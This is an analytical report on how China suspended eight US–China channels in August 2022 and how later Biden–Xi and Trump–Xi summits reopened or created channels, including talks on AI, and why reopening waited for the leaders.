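# How leader summits reopen suspended US–China channels, and whether those channels can survive the next shock

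## The channels China suspended in August 2022

Officials below the presidents handle much of the business between the United States and China. Defense officials meet to discuss policy, naval officers talk about dangerous encounters at sea, investigators exchange information about drug shipments, and telephone lines connect the two defense establishments for emergencies. Each is a channel, meaning a recurring or standing arrangement for officials of the two governments to talk.

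In August 2022 China halted eight channels with the United States at once. The climate talks reopened after Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Bali that November, and the military talks reopened after they met again in Woodside, California, a year later. The episode raised the questions of why officials could not restart a yearly meeting of naval officers on their own, and whether channels reopened by a summit can survive another dispute. These questions have become more pressing because Xi and Donald Trump have since used their own meetings to set up more channels, including one for serious incidents involving artificial intelligence (AI).

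Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, which China claims as its territory, on 2 and 3 August 2022. No American politician of her rank had gone there since 1997, according to Shattuck's *The Legacy of the Nancy Pelosi Visit to Taiwan* (2026). China responded by firing missiles over the island and, on 5 August, announcing eight "countermeasures".

### Four kinds of channel

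Channels differ in what they can do. A phone link is a secure line with a procedure for using it. It has no agenda or schedule, and it is useful in a crisis if someone answers. In an operational safety meeting, officers from the two militaries review recent encounters between their ships and aircraft and discuss how crews should behave in future ones. In a policy dialogue, officials below ministerial rank spend a day or two discussing disagreements between their governments and planning the year's contacts. Leaders' meetings follow no fixed schedule, but leaders can give orders to every ministry at once.

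One kind of military communication can fail while another works, so the channels shouldn't be treated as a single thing that is either on or off. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, telephoned his Chinese counterpart on 30 October 2020 and again on 8 January 2021 to assure him that the United States was not about to attack. Between the two calls, the militaries' annual safety meeting fell through, and each side blamed the other. The South China Morning Post's *What defence dialogues did Beijing cancel after Pelosi’s Taiwan trip* recounts both episodes.

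### The three military channels

China's announcement, *The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures* (2022), has two sentences and eight numbered lines. It does not describe the channels or set any condition for restoring them. The first three numbered lines concern the armed forces.

Theater commanders talks are calls or meetings between the head of US Indo-Pacific Command, who leads all American forces in the region, and the general in charge of one of China's regional commands, or "theaters". Troops of China's Southern and Eastern theaters often encounter American forces at close range in the South China and East China Seas, and direct contact between the commanders might stop a confrontation from escalating. It is unclear whether a series of such talks existed in 2022 for China to cancel. The China Aerospace Studies Institute's *ITOW*, a US Air Force publication, gives the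 ministry's Chinese text alongside a translation. In the Chinese, the ministry cancels the *arranging* of a call between theater leaders, but both English versions omit that word.

Later accounts differ on whether US and Chinese theater commanders had spoken before August 2022. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023), on the Woodside summit, says the two sides were "resuming" these conversations. Admiral Samuel Paparo of Indo-Pacific Command spoke by video to General Wu Yanan of the Southern Theater Command on 9 September 2024. Chinese authorities described this as the first talk ever at theater level, according to the Taipei Times (2024), while CBS News, in *U.S. and Chinese military commanders hold rare phone call*, called it the first in several years. Most likely, the call China dropped in August 2022 was one that officials were still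 setting up, between commanders who had rarely if ever spoken this way.

The Defense Policy Coordination Talks (DPCT) are the regular policy dialogue between the Pentagon and China's defense establishment, and they set the annual agenda for military exchanges, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Military-to-Military Relations* (2021). The Service dates the talks from 2006, while the South China Morning Post dates them from 2005. Beijing had never called them off before August 2022. A deputy assistant secretary of defense chairs the American side. Michael Chase, who then held that post for China, Taiwan and Mongolia, hosted a two-day round at the Pentagon in January 2024, according to MilitarySpot's *Pentagon Officials Host Chinese Counterparts* (2024). The talks range well beyond relations between the two militaries. At the next round, in September 2024, Chase raised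 China's support for Russia's defense industry, North Korean provocations and the Taiwan Strait, according to U.S. Indo-Pacific Command.

The Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA) meetings are operational safety meetings held under a January 1998 agreement, the two countries' first on military consultation. The agreement grew out of the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1996, when China test-fired missiles and the US Navy sent aircraft carriers. The two sides agreed to meet every year to discuss safety at sea, communication between their navies, search and rescue, and what ships should do when they meet. The meetings later came to cover aircraft as well. Before the 2022 suspension, they had failed to take place more than once when relations were bad, most recently in 2020, and had resumed in 2021.

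China cancelled the military meetings in August 2022, but the 1998 agreement and two 2014 memoranda stayed in force. In the memoranda, the militaries had promised to notify each other of major activities and to follow common rules in encounters at sea and in the air. Without the meetings, officers no longer had a regular occasion to complain that the other side had broken the rules.

### Law enforcement and climate

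The next four lines of the announcement deal with police and courts. They cover cooperation more than conversation, since the officials involved pass on evidence, names and requests about particular cases, but this casework stops when contact does. China's Foreign Ministry did not name the agencies involved on either side. In state media, *China unveils sanctions on US over visit* (Zhang, 2022) grouped most of these areas, namely migrants, cross-border crime and narcotics, under judicial cooperation.

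Repatriation of illegal immigrants means the return of Chinese citizens who entered or stayed in the United States unlawfully. This requires Beijing's cooperation, because a government can refuse to take back its citizens. The Diplomat, a magazine on Asian affairs, quotes a State Department official who in late 2021, before the suspension, found China "more willing to engage" at the working level on repatriation and on exit bans, which stop some Americans from leaving China.

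Legal assistance in criminal matters covers requests by one country's prosecutors for evidence or other help from the other country. On the day of the announcement, The Diplomat expected the suspension to also end discussion of Americans under exit bans, three of whom had gone home in the autumn of 2021. This was an inference. The ministry's line does not mention exit bans, and such cases can also go through an embassy.

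The sixth item, cooperation against transnational crimes, is the vaguest of the eight. It could cover almost any offense that crosses a border, and the ministry gave no examples.

Counternarcotics cooperation mattered far more to Washington. Many ingredients of illicit fentanyl, a synthetic opioid, come from China. Both the Trump and Biden administrations had obtained Chinese promises to restrict the trade, but complained about how Beijing carried them out.

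In the last line, China suspended the talks on climate change. John Kerry, Biden's special envoy on climate, led them for the United States. He had visited China twice in 2021, in April and September, and as of August 2022 no other member of Biden's cabinet had been there. The talks were one of the few parts of the relationship that both governments could describe as going well.

### "Cancelling" and "suspending"

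China's Foreign Ministry said it was "canceling" the three military items and "suspending" the other five. The Diplomat took "suspending" to imply that the halt might be temporary, which would make the military cuts more serious. But the choice of verb may only reflect normal usage. People cancel a call or a meeting and suspend an activity already under way, and in the Chinese text the three military items all refer to a call or to meetings.

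Whether China had "cancelled" or "suspended" a channel did not predict which would return first. Climate talks, which were suspended, returned before the cancelled military talks. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2022), on the Bali meeting, lists climate first among the problems on which the presidents agreed to "empower key senior officials" and mentions no military channel. But counternarcotics cooperation, also suspended, did not return until Woodside, along with the military talks. The White House reported no reopening of repatriation, legal assistance or work against transnational crime after any of the three Biden–Xi meetings. At least one of those did return, since by November 2026 Xi was praising the results of cooperation on repatriation. It therefore makes sense to call all eight suspensions, because one government declared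 a halt and the other could hope to see it lifted. A channel that stops meeting without an announcement has lapsed, which is a different problem and often harder to notice.

Both countries had a long history of halting military contacts. The United States suspended them after the Tiananmen Square crackdown of 1989. China broke them off in 2010 over an arms sale to Taiwan and called off a visit by Robert Gates, then US secretary of defense, who did not reach Beijing until January 2011. Gates complained at the time that the military field was the only one in which China held progress hostage. The August 2022 suspensions differed from earlier ones because Beijing extended issue linkage, the practice of making cooperation on one subject depend on the other side's conduct on another, to drugs, migrants and the climate.

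### What stayed open

The list did not cover every channel. It left out talks on trade and the economy, which The Diplomat called arguably China's own top priority, and contact through the embassies. The White House had summoned the Chinese ambassador, Qin Gang, on the evening before the announcement to protest against the military exercises, as PBS reported in *China cuts off vital US contacts over Pelosi Taiwan visit*, and nothing on the list prevented it from doing so again. John Kirby, the White House spokesman, called the cuts "irresponsible" but added that some channels between military officials remained.

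The channels that remained were mostly at the top. Jacob Stokes, an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, counted those between Biden and Xi, between their senior foreign-policy advisers, Jake Sullivan and Yang Jiechi, and between the defense chiefs. He told Xue (2022), in *US, China Trade Accusations Over Beijing’s Military Action Around Taiwan*, that China had cut the lower-level dialogues, which are more scripted and do more to build understanding over time. If he was right, China cut the talks that make an emergency less likely while keeping channels suited to handling one.

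China left in place the Defense Telephone Link, a direct line the two militaries have had since 2007 or 2008 (sources differ), but its reliability was doubtful. In 2015 the two sides agreed on an annex meant to make its use in a crisis more routine. Yet senior Chinese officers did not return calls from their American counterparts in the week of Pelosi's visit, according to a Politico report that the South China Morning Post cites in *China ‘justified’ in cancelling defence talks with US*. Some observers had remarked on China's reluctance to use the link well before then.

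A year later, Chinese defense ministry spokesman Wu Qian still insisted that military communication "has not stopped". *China spells out ‘obstacles’ to resuming high-level military talks with the US*, in the South China Morning Post, reports that he spoke shortly after China attended a conference of defense chiefs in Fiji that the United States co-hosted. He was right that some contact continued, since officers from the two countries could still attend the same conferences, but the DPCT and MMCA meetings did not take place in 2022 or 2023.

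### The presidents' meetings since

Since the suspension, Xi has met Biden three times and Trump four times. The evidence for what they agreed comes largely from readouts, which are the summaries each government publishes of its meetings, and the two sides' readouts often differ.

The Woodside summit brought back the military channels and also produced government talks on AI, which were new in 2023. AI was not among the eight subjects of August 2022, and when officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024, China's Foreign Ministry called it the first dialogue of its kind between the two governments, in a readout relayed by Geopolitechs. Biden and Xi reopened no channels at their Lima meeting in November 2024. They welcomed those that had resumed over the previous year and, according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), also stated that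 humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

Trump and Xi have had less to reopen because the restored military talks continued into Trump's second term. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) puts trade first among the results of their meeting in South Korea. In Beijing the following May, they chartered two economic bodies, which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents as the cornerstone of the visit. They also agreed to hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). In September they again agreed to set up an AI dialogue, this time with a date. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) calls it the China–U.S. AI Dialogue, while the White House calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence"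 dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

In the table below, "created" means that the presidents agreed to set up a channel, which may start work much later. The Board of Trade, for example, was created in May 2026 but began operating only in September, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The Shenzhen entry is based on Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

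| Date | Place | Presidents | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 November 2022 | Bali | Biden, Xi | Reopened climate talks | The White House |
| 15 November 2023 | Woodside | Biden, Xi | Reopened counternarcotics cooperation, DPCT, MMCA meetings and theater commanders talks; created AI talks | The White House |
| 16 November 2024 | Lima | Biden, Xi | Affirmed existing channels; added the statement on nuclear weapons | The White House |
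| Late October 2025 | Busan | Trump, Xi | Agreed a trade deal, with Chinese commitments on fentanyl ingredients | The White House |
| May 2026 | Beijing | Trump, Xi | Created Boards of Trade and Investment; agreed to hold AI talks | The White House, Xinhua |
| 23–25 September 2026 | Washington | Trump, Xi | Created an AI dialogue and an AI incident channel; promised a memorandum on military crisis communication | Xinhua |
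| 19 November 2026 | Shenzhen | Trump, Xi | Affirmed existing cooperation; agreed to draw up an action plan | Xinhua |

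## Why reopening waited for the two presidents

In June 2023 Antony Blinken, then US secretary of state, went to Beijing and asked China to reopen the military channels. "At this moment, China has not agreed to move forward with that," he told reporters, as quoted by CNA (2023), an American research organization. China agreed five months later, when Biden and Xi met in Woodside.

Three main explanations could account for why a president was able to reopen channels when a secretary of state was not. Chinese officials may lack the authority to reopen a channel that their government has closed. Beijing may keep channels closed as leverage. Or both governments may need a summit to change course without seeming to back down. More than one of these can be true, but they imply different things about which channels return first and what it takes to reopen them.

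### Who can say yes in Beijing

In China the Communist Party makes foreign policy and the ministries carry it out. The party's Central Foreign Affairs Commission, which Xi chairs, is the most important body for debating and shaping that policy, according to Cabestan's written testimony to a commission of the US Congress (*Statement for the Record*, 2022). Xi turned it from a "leading small group" into a full commission in 2018, which gave it more formal power over the bureaucracy. Suisheng Zhao, a political scientist at the University of Denver, described this change for the United States Institute of Peace (USIP, 2023) and called the result a "Xi-in-command" model that has replaced the consensus-building among senior leaders that Deng Xiaoping began.

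A law that took effect in July 2023 put this arrangement into statute. According to Xinhua's English text, *The Law on Foreign Relations of the People's Republic of China* (2023), a "central leading body" makes policy and supervises how others carry it out. The Foreign Ministry conducts diplomacy and handles leaders' exchanges with their foreign counterparts. The Central Military Commission (CMC), which commands the armed forces and which Xi also chairs, handles military exchanges. So the Foreign Ministry announced the cancellation of the three military channels in 2022, but it does not run them.

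There is plenty of evidence that Xi decides the big questions, but it doesn't show that a yearly meeting of naval officers needs his consent. Sun (2022) told the same congressional commission that he makes key foreign-policy decisions personally. Her example was the Belt and Road Initiative, China's program of overseas infrastructure, which is a far bigger matter than the naval meeting. The commission's own report, USCC (2022), found that decisions about using the armed forces depend increasingly on his personal discretion.

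The military's internal rules are better evidence. Snape, in *PLA Tremors and the Chairman in Charge*, reconstructs the "chairman responsibility system", under which the chairman of the Central Military Commission (CMC) decides all major military questions. The CMC's work rules, revised at the first executive meeting of Xi's chairmanship in November 2012, list matters that need the chairman's approval, reportedly including troop operations, senior appointments and "important foreign military exchanges". The rules are not public, so Snape relies on a 2018 Chinese journal article that describes them. Talks that China has publicly cancelled over Taiwan almost certainly count as "important", though it is unclear whether a routine round of policy talks does.

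The officers who manage these contacts work several levels below Xi, in the CMC's Office of International Military Cooperation. *Managing the PLA's Military Diplomacy* (Sbragia and Allen 2022) covers this office, one of whose leaders co-chaired the Defense Policy Coordination Talks of September 2021. According to the Jamestown Foundation, the office ranks two or more military grades below the CMC and would normally report to it through an intermediary. A proposal to reopen talks would have to go up through those layers as a request for instructions, and the answer would have to come back down. Snape notes that too many requests can jam this system.

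Officials also have personal reasons to wait. Freeman and McFarland (2026), in *Seatbelts for Speeders*, argue that lower-level Chinese officials who deal directly with a foreign government risk being accused of foreign influence. These officials therefore don't want to talk to the Americans until the top leaders have decided on a response, which can take days or longer. This is the authors' explanation for why calls go unanswered in a crisis, but an official thinking of proposing new talks would face the same risk.

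Xi's control has limits. Chatham House's *Who decides China's foreign policy?* (2021) found that some Chinese actors keep a degree of autonomy, citing five large power companies that were resisting Beijing's climate policies. But being able to resist a policy does not mean a company can lift a suspension.

A more serious problem for the authority explanation is that Chinese officers have often talked to the Pentagon without a leaders' meeting beforehand. Sbragia and Allen record a telephone call on 20 October 2020 and, a week later, the first session of a new working group on crisis communications, when relations were very poor. They also record a video conference on 19 August 2021, three weeks before Biden and Xi spoke by telephone. Xi may well have approved all of these, but he can approve a channel by signing a document in Beijing. The need for his approval therefore explains why Chinese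 officials had to wait for him, but not why he waited for a meeting with Biden.

### How a meeting becomes an instruction

Under Hu Jintao, Xi's predecessor, the White House could also reach the president through Dai Bingguo, an adviser it knew to be close to Hu. Yang Jiechi later held Dai's title under Xi, but the post was diminished, the Taipei Times (2015) reported, and American officials were not sure that their messages reached Xi.

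Biden's team concluded that it should deal with Xi directly. Kurt Campbell, Biden's coordinator for the Indo-Pacific, said in November 2021 that lower-level meetings had become less effective since Xi consolidated power, according to Magnier in the South China Morning Post. That same month, a senior official told reporters that talks with China had become more substantive in some areas since the presidents' call of 9 September (White House, 2021). But the administration had an interest in showing the call had worked, and the August video conference suggests that military contact was already picking up before the call.

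China's government also prefers to work through the leaders. It calls this "head-of-state diplomacy", in which the leaders set the direction in person and the ministries follow. Foreign Minister Wang Yi called it the "anchor" of all China's diplomacy in March 2026 (Chinese Foreign Ministry, *Wang Yi*, 2026). A ministry spokesman had called it "irreplaceable" for relations with the United States the previous September (Mo, *Head-of-state diplomacy 'irreplaceable' for steering China-US ties*, 2025). Wang Dong, a professor at Peking University, applied the idea to Trump's visit to Beijing, which he expected to help restart cooperation on subjects such as drugs and AI (China News Service, *Head-of-State Diplomacy Serves as the Anchor of Stability for China-US Relations*, 2026). These statements are partly praise for Xi, since they credit him with whatever goes well, but they also match how Chinese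 ministries explain their own meetings.

The process begins before the presidents meet, when officials negotiate what the two will announce. In March 2026, Wang Yi called for "thorough preparations" for the year's leaders' meetings, with results to come under the presidents' "strategic guidance" (Chinese Foreign Ministry, 2026). The presidents then meet and endorse some or all of what their officials have prepared. Each government publishes a readout, and Chinese officials call whatever the leaders agreed their "consensus" or "common understandings". Ministries cite that consensus when they arrange their own meetings. A Chinese official who invites an American counterpart is then carrying out Xi's decision instead of acting on their own initiative.

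Chinese officials have spoken of carrying out the two presidents' understandings in almost the same words for three years. In September 2023 China's finance ministry said that its new working groups with the US Treasury would "follow through on" the presidents' understandings in Bali. On 27 May 2026 Wang Yi told American business and policy figures in New York that China was ready to "implement the important consensus" of the two leaders, according to CGTN (2026), a state broadcaster. After American and Chinese officers met in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026 to talk about preventing crises, the Chinese defense ministry said they had discussed how to deliver on the presidents' consensus, in a statement carried by Global Times (2026). On 19 November, in Shenzhen, Xi told Trump that the key to keeping up the momentum was concrete action to implement their consensus, Xinhua reported.

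Ministries also use the phrase to press the other side to act. The defense ministry's spokesperson said he hoped that the United States, too, would follow through. But ministries rarely say what the consensus contains, and they can attach the phrase to work they would have done anyway. The November meeting, for instance, was the working group's fourth. The phrase is therefore weak evidence that a summit caused a particular meeting.

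In Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to build a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability". In arms control, "strategic stability" usually means a nuclear balance in which neither side gains by striking first. Wang Yi gave the term a much broader meaning, according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat expounds on new vision of China-U.S. relations* (2026). He said that the two countries should mainly cooperate, keep competition moderate and differences manageable, and avoid war. He added that relations should not go up and down like a roller coaster, and that the new phrase would guide them for three years and beyond. His explanation does not commit either government to keeping a channel open during a dispute. Shattuck doubts that the formula can last while the two governments disagree so deeply about Taiwan.

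### What Washington's officials needed from their president

American officials also look to their president for a mandate. After Biden and Xi spoke in March 2022, a White House official said that the two had "tasked their teams" to follow up, and that both sides saw no substitute for contact between the leaders (White House, 2022). After Bali, Biden directed his officials to keep up communication with China. *Janet Yellen reveals a China/U.S. working group to ease tensions* (Hussein, 2023) attributes his cabinet members' 2023 visits to Beijing to that directive.

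Biden's officials, however, had wanted the suspended channels back from the start. They needed the president for concessions rather than for permission to talk. In the spring of 2023 the Pentagon asked for a meeting between Lloyd Austin, the defense secretary, and his Chinese counterpart, Li Shangfu, at a conference in Singapore. China refused unless Washington lifted the sanctions it had placed on Li in 2018 over purchases of Russian weapons. Biden said his administration was considering lifting them, the State Department retracted the remark, and China then declined the meeting. Yun Sun, the analyst who had testified on Xi's decision-making, recounts this in a 2023 Foreign Affairs essay on the silence between the two militaries.

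### Comparing the explanations with the record

If a lack of authority were the only obstacle, any meeting between Biden and Xi should have been enough to reopen every channel, because Xi could approve it himself. If Beijing was using the channels as leverage, it should have suspended the ones Washington wanted most, kept open the ones it valued itself, and reopened the suspended ones when it got something in return or when the lack of contact became too harmful. If Beijing was trying to save face, only the channels it had suspended publicly should have needed a summit, because only their reopening would be a visible change of course.

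Officials met through several channels in the weeks before Woodside while other channels stayed shut, which allows a comparison. The table's 2023 dates come from *Biden-Xi Woodside Summit and the Slow Rehabilitation of US-PRC Ties* (Gupta, 2024).

| Channel | Suspended in August 2022? | When it reopened or met |
|---|---|---|
| Climate talks | Yes | Reopened after Bali, November 2022 |
| Commercial issues working group | No (new) | Set up in August 2023 |
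| Economic Working Group | No (new) | First met on 23 October 2023 |
| Financial Working Group | No (new) | First met on 25 October 2023 |
| Maritime and arms-control consultations | No | Met on 3 and 7 November 2023 |
| DPCT and MMCA meetings | Yes | Reopened at Woodside, 15 November 2023 |
| Counternarcotics cooperation | Yes | Reopened at Woodside, 15 November 2023 |

The Bali summit is strong evidence that a lack of authority wasn't the only obstacle to reopening the channels. Xi could have restored all of them there, but he restored only one. Amber Wang reported in the South China Morning Post, before the Woodside summit, that Xi had also rejected an American offer to restore military communication. If so, the question had already reached him, and the military channels stayed closed because he wanted them closed.

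Sun offers a reason why he might. She writes that Beijing believes silence makes American forces nervous and therefore more careful, while talks let the United States keep operating near China without fear of the consequences. Freeman and McFarland similarly write that Chinese leaders see crisis hotlines as "seatbelts for speeders". Jacob Stokes, a Washington analyst quoted in The Express Tribune, also thinks China wants its rivals to worry and then change how their forces behave. These analysts mostly infer Beijing's motives from its conduct, but Li came close to confirming their argument in Singapore. When asked about dangerous Chinese maneuvers, he asked why foreign warships and aircraft were always circling near China in the first place.

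Leverage explains China's choice of channels well. China left trade off its 2022 list of suspensions and waited longest to resume military and counternarcotics talks, both of which Washington badly wanted. Leverage explains less well why climate talks resumed first, since climate was also a priority for Biden. China also did not get the reduction in American military activity near China that Sun says it wanted. Gupta's account of Woodside includes no American promise to make one, yet Beijing reopened the talks.

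Zhao suggests that economic trouble may have changed Beijing's position. China was in a deep downturn, with foreign investment falling sharply, and he thinks Xi realized that talk of an American threat was making it worse. At Woodside, Xi courted American business, and Chinese media paused their usual attacks on the United States. On this reading, Beijing gave up its leverage to limit the economic damage from hostility.

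China's policy had begun to change well before the summit. Campbell told The Wire China (2023) in July that Chinese officials had abruptly begun to re-engage a few months earlier, after refusing to. Gupta traces the recovery to a meeting in Vienna in May between Wang Yi and Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser. The summit may therefore have caused very little, and both it and the reopening may have followed from an earlier decision in Beijing to improve relations. But the military channels stayed closed in June, when Blinken asked to restore them, and for the five months that followed. Sun had thought in July that China might resume the talks before the summit to help it go smoothly, but China waited until the summit itself.

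Saving face is the best explanation for that last delay. In the table, every channel that China had not suspended met before Woodside, while the military and counternarcotics channels waited for it. Announcing in July that the military talks would resume, with American ships still sailing near Taiwan, would have looked like a retreat for China. At Woodside, resuming them was one item in a package that both presidents could present as a success. The dispute over Li also ended without either government giving in. Washington kept its sanctions on him, but China soon had a new defense minister, Dong Jun, who was not under sanctions and could speak to Austin. The evidence for this motive is circumstantial because it rests on timing, not on anything Chinese officials have said. Bali would also have provided the same cover a year earlier, so saving face can explain why the military channels reopened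 at a summit but not why they reopened at the second one.

### Did ministers create the economic and financial groups on their own?

The Economic and Financial Working Groups, which began in September 2023, seem to show that ministers can open a channel without the presidents. Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen and Vice Premier He Lifeng reached an understanding in Beijing in July, and their ministries announced the groups on 22 September. The US Treasury leads the economic group with China's finance ministry and the financial group with China's central bank. Both groups meet at vice-ministerial level and report to the Treasury secretary and the vice premier. The economic group first met in a two-hour video call, according to the US Treasury. The financial group later exchanged contact lists for financial emergencies, which serve roughly the purpose intended for a military hotline.

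Yet both governments also traced the working groups to the presidents' meeting in Bali. The U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Department Announces Launch of Economic and Financial Working Groups* (2023) mentions the understanding between Yellen and He first, then Biden's directive after Bali. The Chinese finance ministry's statement, in Xinhua's *China, U.S. launch economic, financial working groups* (2023), puts the presidents first. The difference fits a Chinese system in which officials are safest when they are carrying out a leader's decision.

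Neither statement says that Biden and Xi agreed in Bali to create these groups, and 312 days passed between that meeting and the announcement. Most likely, the presidents gave general permission to talk, and Yellen and He decided what to do with it. That permission lasted through the dispute over the Chinese balloon that crossed the United States in February 2023.

So the groups are only a partial counterexample. They show that leaders need not approve each new body at a summit, but ministers may still need some mandate to act. The groups also don't help much in choosing among the three explanations, because all three predict that an economic channel would open easily. Under the 2023 law, Chinese departments may conduct exchanges in their own fields, so the finance ministry needed no decision from the CMC. China had never suspended economic talks, so it had nothing to reverse. It also wanted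 American investment.

### Different channels, different obstacles

The authority explanation best fits the climate talks. Kerry was waiting for a signal from Bali, and the talks could resume once the presidents had met. For counternarcotics, leverage is more convincing because Washington made a visible concession, removing a Chinese police laboratory from a trade blacklist the day after Woodside. For the policy talks and maritime safety meetings, leverage explains the long closure, including Xi's decision not to reopen them at Bali, and face-saving explains why they reopened at Woodside.

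The theater commanders did not speak until September 2024, almost ten months after the presidents approved their talks, so a leader's permission does not guarantee a prompt conversation. But channels that are already open can keep running without a new summit. American and Chinese officers kept meeting in 2025 before Trump and Xi held their first meeting of Trump's second term.

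## What officials negotiate before a summit, and what each side gives

Officials spent the six months before Biden and Xi's roughly four-hour talk at Woodside working out what the two presidents could announce. Washington wanted the military channels restored, Chinese action against the chemicals used to make fentanyl, and the release of Americans held in China. Beijing wanted relief from particular sanctions and export controls, and it wanted Washington to change what it says about Taiwan.

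### From Vienna to Woodside

Sullivan and Wang Yi met in Vienna on 10 and 11 May 2023. Their governments had had little contact since February, when the United States shot down the Chinese balloon. The talks lasted more than eight hours, about half of which was interpretation. On a White House (2023) press call, a senior official said Sullivan had complained that the two governments were not communicating about drugs and had raised the cases of detained Americans. The only agreement the official reported was that Sullivan and Wang would keep using their own channel. When a reporter asked about guaranteed communication in a crisis, the official had no progress to announce.

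*Wang Yi Holds a Meeting with Assistant to the US President* (2023), the account from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes the meeting as a discussion of ways to "remove obstacles" in relations. Over the following months, Chinese officials named two such obstacles: a US trade restriction on a police laboratory and the sanctions on the defense minister, Li Shangfu.

Blinken went to Beijing in June with requests on drugs and military contact. China refused to reopen the military channels, but Blinken (2023), in *Post Chinese President Meeting Press Availability*, announced an agreement to "explore setting up a working group or joint effort" on fentanyl's chemical ingredients. China had restricted fentanyl-type drugs as a class in 2019, and according to Gupta, Chinese officials had told Blinken that his demands amounted to "forcing others to take medicine for one's own illness".

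Three more senior Americans visited that summer: Yellen, Kerry and Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary. Yellen's visit led to the economic and financial groups. During Raimondo's visit in August, the two sides agreed to hold vice-ministerial talks on commercial issues twice a year and lower-level talks on export controls, according to Sung, Tsering and colleagues (2023) at the United States Institute of Peace. China got talks on export controls but no relief from them, and on 17 October, less than a month before Woodside, the Commerce Department tightened its limits on selling advanced chips to China. Over the same period, Beijing turned down more than a dozen other American requests for senior meetings, Sung and colleagues write.

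Sullivan and Wang met again in Malta in mid-September. Wang, by then also foreign minister, visited Washington on 26 and 27 October and met Blinken, Sullivan and Biden. Observers widely saw the trip as preparation for the summit. Defense officials were preparing too. Xanthi Carras, the Pentagon's director for China, attended a defense conference in Beijing on 29 October to try to restart direct military contact. Her superior, Michael Chase, then met the Chinese defense attaché in Washington.

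By mid-November the presidents had few details left to negotiate. The White House wrote in its readout that they "welcomed" the resumption of drug cooperation and military talks, which suggests that both had already been decided. Officials had prepared less on AI, and the presidents only "affirmed the need" to address its risks through government talks. One item did depend on the two men. Xi had refused to take a call from Biden after the balloon incident, but Gupta reports that at Woodside Xi agreed that each would answer if the other called. The climate envoys, whose channel was already open, released their joint Sunnylands statement the day before the summit.

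### The police laboratory

The clearest exchange of 2023 concerned the Institute of Forensic Science, part of China's Ministry of Public Security, the national police. In 2020 the US Commerce Department put the institute on its Entity List over alleged abuses against Uyghurs and other minorities in Xinjiang. Suppliers need a license to sell American goods to anyone on the list, and in practice the institute lost access to most American goods.

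China argued that American export controls on the institute hurt the fight against drugs by hindering the work of the National Narcotics Laboratory, which has centers in Beijing and four provinces (Congressional Research Service, 2023). Qin Gang, then China's ambassador in Washington, had made a similar complaint in 2022, calling it "shocking" that the United States would ask for more help on fentanyl while sanctioning the institute (Reuters, *Biden removes sanctions from Chinese institute in push for fentanyl help*, 2023).

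In July 2023 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese officials had told Blinken in Beijing they would cooperate on fentanyl only if Washington lifted the restrictions, according to a summary in Export Compliance Daily's *Lawmakers Urge Biden Not to Remove China Sanctions for Cooperation on Fentanyl* (2023).

The Commerce Department took the institute off the list on 16 November, the day after Woodside. This exchange is documented, because the demand was reported and two American officials linked the removal to Chinese cooperation on the record. Matthew Miller, the State Department's spokesman, said that the listing had been "a barrier to achieving cooperation" and that removing it was appropriate given the steps China was willing to take (Ching, 2023, *US Lifts Sanctions on Chinese Institute to Seek Fentanyl Cooperation*). Matthew Axelrod, the Commerce official in charge of enforcing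 export controls, told a House subcommittee in December that China had not been willing to cooperate while the institute was on the list.

The legal notice discloses much less. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Entity List Removal* (2023) attributes the decision to a review by a committee of several departments and does not mention fentanyl or any change in the institute's conduct. Its docket number begins with 231114, which suggests the department had the rule ready on 14 November, a day before the presidents met. The notice also explains that the committee must vote unanimously to remove a name from the list but needs only a majority to add one, so Washington could reverse this concession more easily than it had made it.

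Chinese state media described the removal as Washington correcting its own mistake, rather than as half of a bargain, in Yu (2023), *US removes Chinese institutions from 'Entity List' over narcotics*. By that account, China owed nothing in return.

At about the time of the removal, however, China warned its companies against selling fentanyl ingredients and equipment, according to the South China Morning Post's *US-China relations*. Axelrod testified that Chinese measures had led some companies to stop operating, though he thought it was too early for measurable results. Gupta writes that China also began reporting incidents, for the first time in nearly three years, to an international database that police use to intercept drug chemicals.

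If China had not reported for nearly three years, it had stopped in about early 2021, after the blacklisting but well before Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. Drug cooperation was therefore already weak when China formally suspended it in August 2022. The timing fits China's claim that the blacklisting was a real obstacle, but doesn't prove it. It also means Washington got back somewhat more than it had lost in the suspension.

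### The sanctions on Li Shangfu

China tried for a similar exchange over Li and failed. Li became defense minister in March 2023 while under American sanctions imposed in 2018, and China made lifting them a condition for a meeting with Austin. Mao Ning, a Foreign Ministry spokeswoman, asked in late May what "sincerity and meaning" communication could have while Washington was sanctioning Chinese officials, as Axios' *U.S.-China tensions dominated Singapore security dialogue* (2023) reports.

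Washington replied that the sanctions did not prevent Li from meeting American officials. Austin dismissed the complaint as "just a false narrative". He told reporters that Russia had surely sanctioned him, yet he could still speak to Russia's defense minister if he wanted to, according to Bloomberg (2023). Austin had a point about the law, but China objected on grounds of status, because it didn't want its minister to sit down as an equal with a government that was punishing him.

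The sanctions can explain why the two ministers did not meet, but not why China closed the other military channels. China cancelled the policy talks and safety meetings, neither of which requires a minister to attend, seven months before Li took office. His predecessor had met Austin for more than an hour in Singapore in June 2022, according to Levine and Stephenson's *Three Takeaways on U.S.-China Relations After the Shangri-La Summit*, yet China still cancelled the talks two months later.

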